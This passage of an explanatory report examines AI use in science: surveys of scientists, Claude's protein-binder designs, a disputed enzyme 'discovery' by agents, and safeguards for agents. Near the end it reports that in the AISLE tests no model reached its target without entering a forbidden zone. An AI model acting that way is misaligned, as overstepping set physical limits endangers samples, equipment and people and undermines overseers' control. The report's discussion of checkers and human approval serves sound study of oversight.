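Few scientists have time to recheck every step, so it matters whether the agent states lower confidence in the steps most likely to be wrong. Suppose a scientist can recheck five steps and will find and fix any error in them.

| Checking | Projects that succeed |
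|---|---|
| None | 36% |
| Five steps chosen at random | 46% |
| The five least confident steps, if they contain four-fifths of the expected errors | 82% |
| All 20 steps, with four in five errors caught and repaired | 82% |

If an agent reports lower confidence on the steps it is more likely to get wrong, five checks can achieve as much as 20 weaker ones. If it reported 95% confidence on every step, the scientist would have to pick the five at random, and if it reported 99%, the scientist might decide not to check any.

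Finding errors late also wastes laboratory time. Suppose an experiment has 20 steps, each taking a day and carrying a 5% chance of error. If only the final measurement reveals that something went wrong, and it doesn't show where, the laboratory has to start again and will need an average of 56 days to get a correct result. If a check at the end of each day catches four in five errors and the laboratory repeats only the faulty step, the average falls to about 26 days. Both figures assume that the laboratory can recognize a wrong final result. If the result looks plausible and is reported with high confidence, the laboratory stops after 20 days and somebody else bases a project on the error.

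### Faster at the desk than at the bench

The best data on whether these weaknesses affect working scientists come from Google, Google DeepMind and MIT's FutureTech research group. In *AI in Science* (September 2026), Codreanu, Imas and colleagues combined a sample of 15 million conversations with Google's Gemini, an inventory of more than 2,600 specialized scientific models and a survey of 637 scientists in the United States and Britain.

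Nearly half of the scientists used AI every day. Sina's *MIT、谷歌发布重磅报告* (2026) reports that about three-quarters said it saved them time, on average 6.9 hours a week. They put nearly 30% of that time into producing more research and about a fifth into experiments and data collection. Quantitative analysis and modelling was the most common task in the Gemini conversations about research, at about 42%.

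Laboratory work did not speed up to match. The scientists most often named physical experiments and data collection as the constraint on progress (24% overall, and 30% in the physical sciences and engineering). Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that about 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage of research over the past two years, and 41% had a larger backlog of untested hypotheses.

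Slow laboratory work limits how much time AI can save. Suppose a project takes 60 days at a desk and 40 in the laboratory. If AI makes the desk work ten times faster, the project takes 46 days instead of 100. Even if the desk work were instant, the project would still take 40 days. If a confident but wrong plan means the 40 days of laboratory work have to be repeated, the total rises to 86 days, and the saving falls from 54 days to 14.

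Checking AI output also takes up some of the time saved. Codreanu told Hall that 89% of the scientists who save time spend more than a tenth of that time on checking, and 46% spend more than a quarter. For someone who saves 6.9 hours a week, a quarter is about 1.7 hours. The checking is worthwhile if it works, but the survey didn't measure how many errors it caught.

Scientists may also be adapting their questions to what they can check. Sina reports that nearly half said AI pushed them towards incremental topics with plenty of data and clear success criteria, while fewer than 30% had become more willing to take on risky, unfamiliar ones. But more than 60% said AI had broadened their research.

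These are self-reports. Nobody timed the scientists' work, and the team recruited them through online panels, which may attract frequent AI users. A bottleneck can also move for reasons unrelated to AI, such as a cut in a laboratory's budget. The larger backlog could be useful, because a laboratory can choose better ideas from 100 than from ten. But it needs some way to rank them, and the models in SciPredict were no more accurate when they were confident than when they were not.

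Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed more than half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists who use ChatGPT. The scientists asked for a clarification, a check or a revision after about a third of their requests, and did so more often when a request required more expertise. They may have checked some of the other answers without telling ChatGPT, for example by running the code or opening the paper.

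### 318,000 designs and 17 binders

AI can now generate protein designs far more easily than people can test them. Anthropic's *How Claude designed protein binders against scorpion neurotoxins* (2026) describes an internal research model that designed small proteins meant to attach tightly to scorpion toxins, a possible first step towards a new antivenom. The model worked from one prompt and four follow-ups that Anthropic had developed with Citrini Research, an investment research firm. *Citrini Therapeutics* (Citrini, 2026) describes an overnight run in August in which Claude started more than 300 subagents and used more than 300 graphics processors at once.

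EconoTimes' *Anthropic Identifies 17 Scorpion Toxin Binders From Claude Designs* (2026) gives the numbers:

| Stage | Designs |
|---|---|
| Generated in 64 hours | 318,484 |
| Tested in a laboratory | 211 |
| Met the criteria for binding | 17 |

Claude chose 180 of the 211, and researchers added the other 31. Adaptyv Bio and Twist Bioscience did the tests. The 17 binders covered four of the five toxins. Some designs were supposed to bind several toxins, which would be very useful in an antivenom, but none met the criteria for more than one.

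The laboratory tested about one design in 1,500. Nobody knows how many of the others would have worked. If they bind at only a tenth of the rate of the tested ones, more than 2,500 of them are still binders, but no one can say which. Generating another 300,000 designs would help only if the model could also pick better ones to test.

Testing every design would be too expensive. EconoTimes put the laboratory cost of Citrini's experiment near $150,000. If that covered the 211 designs, each cost about $700, and testing them all at that price would cost more than $220 million. Automation will lower the price. Sina describes the DREAM Cloud Lab, for which the US National Science Foundation gave Northwestern University $20 million in July 2026. The lab plans to make and characterize more than 300,000 proteins in four years, about as many as Claude designed in 64 hours.

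Binding is also an early test. The laboratories used toxins made by genetic engineering, not taken from venom, and nobody has yet tested whether the binders stop a toxin from harming cells or protect a mouse. Each of these tests is slower than the last and will probably eliminate some of the 17.

The 8% success rate depends as much on the targets as on Claude. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* describes an earlier campaign in which Claude Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview designed binders for 14 of 15 targets. Wilke (2026), in *Has Anthropic solved the peptide-binder design problem?*, quotes Adaptyv's count of 354 binders among 1,320 designs, or 27%. Adaptyv also found that laboratory cells could produce 95% of the designed proteins, matching the best result from one of its competitions for human experts. So the models are good at this work, and a laboratory that needs a binder for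 an ordinary target may have to test only a few dozen designs. But Anthropic says laboratory validation still takes weeks.

### The dispute over a discovery by 950 agents

Anthropic's other prominent biology result of 2026 raised the question of how much testing a finding needs before it counts as a discovery. On 23 September, *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) announced that Claude had "autonomously discovered" an enzyme system with only high-level direction from scientists. CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that biologists turned into a gene-editing tool, also first attracted attention as an odd pattern of repeated DNA.

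*Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic asked agents running Claude Mythos 5 to search a database of 1.9 billion groups of related proteins for new systems built around reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. One agent carried out each task and a second reviewed it. In 21.5 hours and 949 sessions, with no human input, the agents scored 3,564 families of possible partner genes and filed 19 reports for people to review.

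The result came from an agent's detour. While reading the raw DNA next to an unusual enzyme from a virus that infects bacteria, the agent wrote that it could see a repeating pattern "by eye". It counted the repeats, compared them with known systems, searched the literature and filed a report. Anthropic's scientists then showed in the laboratory that the repeats produce a set of distinct short RNAs. They have not shown that the enzyme is active or that it acts on those RNAs, and they don't know what the system does.

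Anthropic argues that the agents found an arrangement no one had described, chose to pursue it without being told to, and produced a report good enough to justify experiments. Only a handful of known systems share the arrangement's features, and all of them can cut, copy or paste DNA, which makes it a promising candidate for further work.

Some biologists reject the word "discovery" for AI findings. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), summarizing reporting by MIT Technology Review, cites a biologist's widely shared post arguing that finding a strange cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part, and that the real discovery is working out what it does. The chief executive of the drugmaker Eli Lilly endorsed the post. MIT Technology Review's *AIを「発見の主体」に据えるAI企業、科学の営みとのずれ* accepts that narrowing the candidates is valuable, but objects to AI companies presenting their systems as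 discoverers rather than tools like the microscope.

Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said his team had already found this pattern. He had regularly discussed his work with Claude and wondered whether Anthropic's team had learned from those conversations. Anthropic denies this, and Mestre has stopped using Claude.

The two sides agree on most of the facts about the enzyme. The agents found a real pattern, its function is unknown, and people did the laboratory work. Whether that counts as a discovery depends on the definition, and biologists have often published new gene families before knowing their function. But Anthropic's wording encourages a stronger reading, because CRISPR became famous for what it does.

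The priority claim matters more for the reliability of agents. An agent can support a claim of novelty by searching the literature, but a search can't find another laboratory's unpublished work. If Mestre's team had kept its result private, even a flawless search would have missed it, and the second agent could not have noticed the gap, though a specialist who knows what colleagues are working on might have.

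### Comparing the main scientific uses

The same model can be safe to rely on for one kind of work and risky for another. The table compares five uses by what can catch an error and what happens if the error is missed.

| Use | Available verifier | Cost of a confident error | Human role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal mathematics | Proof checker | Low for the proof itself, higher if a definition is wrong | Confirm that the formal statement means what it should |
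| Data analysis | Rerun of the code, data with a known answer | Some computing time if someone notices, a false conclusion if no one does | Choose the tests, trace the data to their source, judge the method |
| Literature review | The cited papers and database records | A false premise for later work, or an experiment that others have already done | Open the sources that matter most, look for what is missing |
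| Experiment planning | Expert judgment or a small pilot, then the experiment | Samples, money and weeks of work | Decide which experiment comes first and which controls it needs |
| Autonomous experiments | Measurements, reference samples, software that screens commands | Spoiled samples, damaged equipment or injury | Set limits, approve irreversible steps, repair faults |

Data analysis looks safer than it is, because code can run without failing on flawed data and give the same wrong result every time. Anthropic's *agents in biology* lists several data errors that agents make when they collect genetic sequences. Agents mix records from GenBank and RefSeq, treat partial genomes as complete, confuse the names of a virus's genome segments, and miss records because databases label them inconsistently. GenBank holds sequences as laboratories submit them, and RefSeq holds curated versions of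 many of the same sequences, so an agent that mixes the two may count one virus twice.

Literature review deserves more attention than it usually gets in debates about AI scientists. Liao and colleagues found that reading and writing account for more than half of the average scientist's research messages to ChatGPT. Citations are easy to check because anyone can open the cited paper, but the test with planted errors showed that an agent may not do so unless the harness requires it. Missing papers are harder to catch because there is no citation to check.

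In experiment planning, the harm from a model's overconfidence depends on how much the experiment costs. Suppose an experiment costs $10,000 to run and is worth $20,000 to a laboratory if it succeeds. If the model estimates an 80% chance of success, the expected profit is $6,000, but if the true chance is 20%, the expected loss is $6,000. If the experiment costs only $100, it is worth running at either probability.

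Autonomous experiments provide real measurements to check against, but only after the action, which is too late if the action was dangerous. In AISLE, no model reached its target without entering a forbidden zone. Until a model can reliably avoid forbidden zones while reaching its target in simulation, people should set the physical limits in hardware or in software that the model can't change.

### Safeguards with evidence and safeguards without

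The evidence is strongest for verifiers that don't depend on a model's opinion, such as proof checkers and code runs. Three ways of using models as checkers have also done well in tests and are easy to adopt: choosing a checker from a different model family, giving it detailed instructions and letting it see the research files.

Evidence for safeguards against overconfidence is narrower. Withholding inconsistent answers worked on short factual questions, and extra reasoning improved the Claude 5.5 models' ranges on a simulated plate. Testing an agent on reference samples is sound laboratory practice, but it is still unknown how well a good result predicts the agent's performance on unfamiliar samples.

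Other safeguards are already in use without published evidence of how much they help. Claude Science, Anthropic's software for researchers, has a reviewer agent that checks citations and calculations before the user receives the results, according to R&D World. The design is promising, since most of the successful checkers had a specific job of this kind. But if the reviewer runs on the same model as the agent it reviews, both may miss the same errors. Google rehearses robot commands on a digital copy of the bench, which should prevent collisions, and other rules require a person to approve each command. Nobody has reported how many accidents either safeguard avoids, and a tired scientist who has to approve 200 commands a day may stop checking them.

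Some proposals are still little more than arguments. Anthropic wants biological databases that agents can navigate as reliably as people do, which would address the cause of the duplicated viruses. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), based on conversations with ten of the company's researchers and engineers, calls validation the biggest question for science funders. It also asks for datasets that agents can use and for help to keep peer review working. Kalai and colleagues' proposal that major benchmarks penalize wrong answers has a sound mathematical basis, but no one has shown that it would make models more careful in a laboratory.

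A laboratory can test a vendor's reviewer agent itself instead of waiting for the vendor to do it. It could plant 50 realistic errors in copies of its old analyses, mix them with clean copies and count what the agent flags. If the agent caught 40 of the errors, its true detection rate on errors of that kind would probably lie between 67% and 89%. The laboratory could also use the clean copies to measure how much time false alarms waste.
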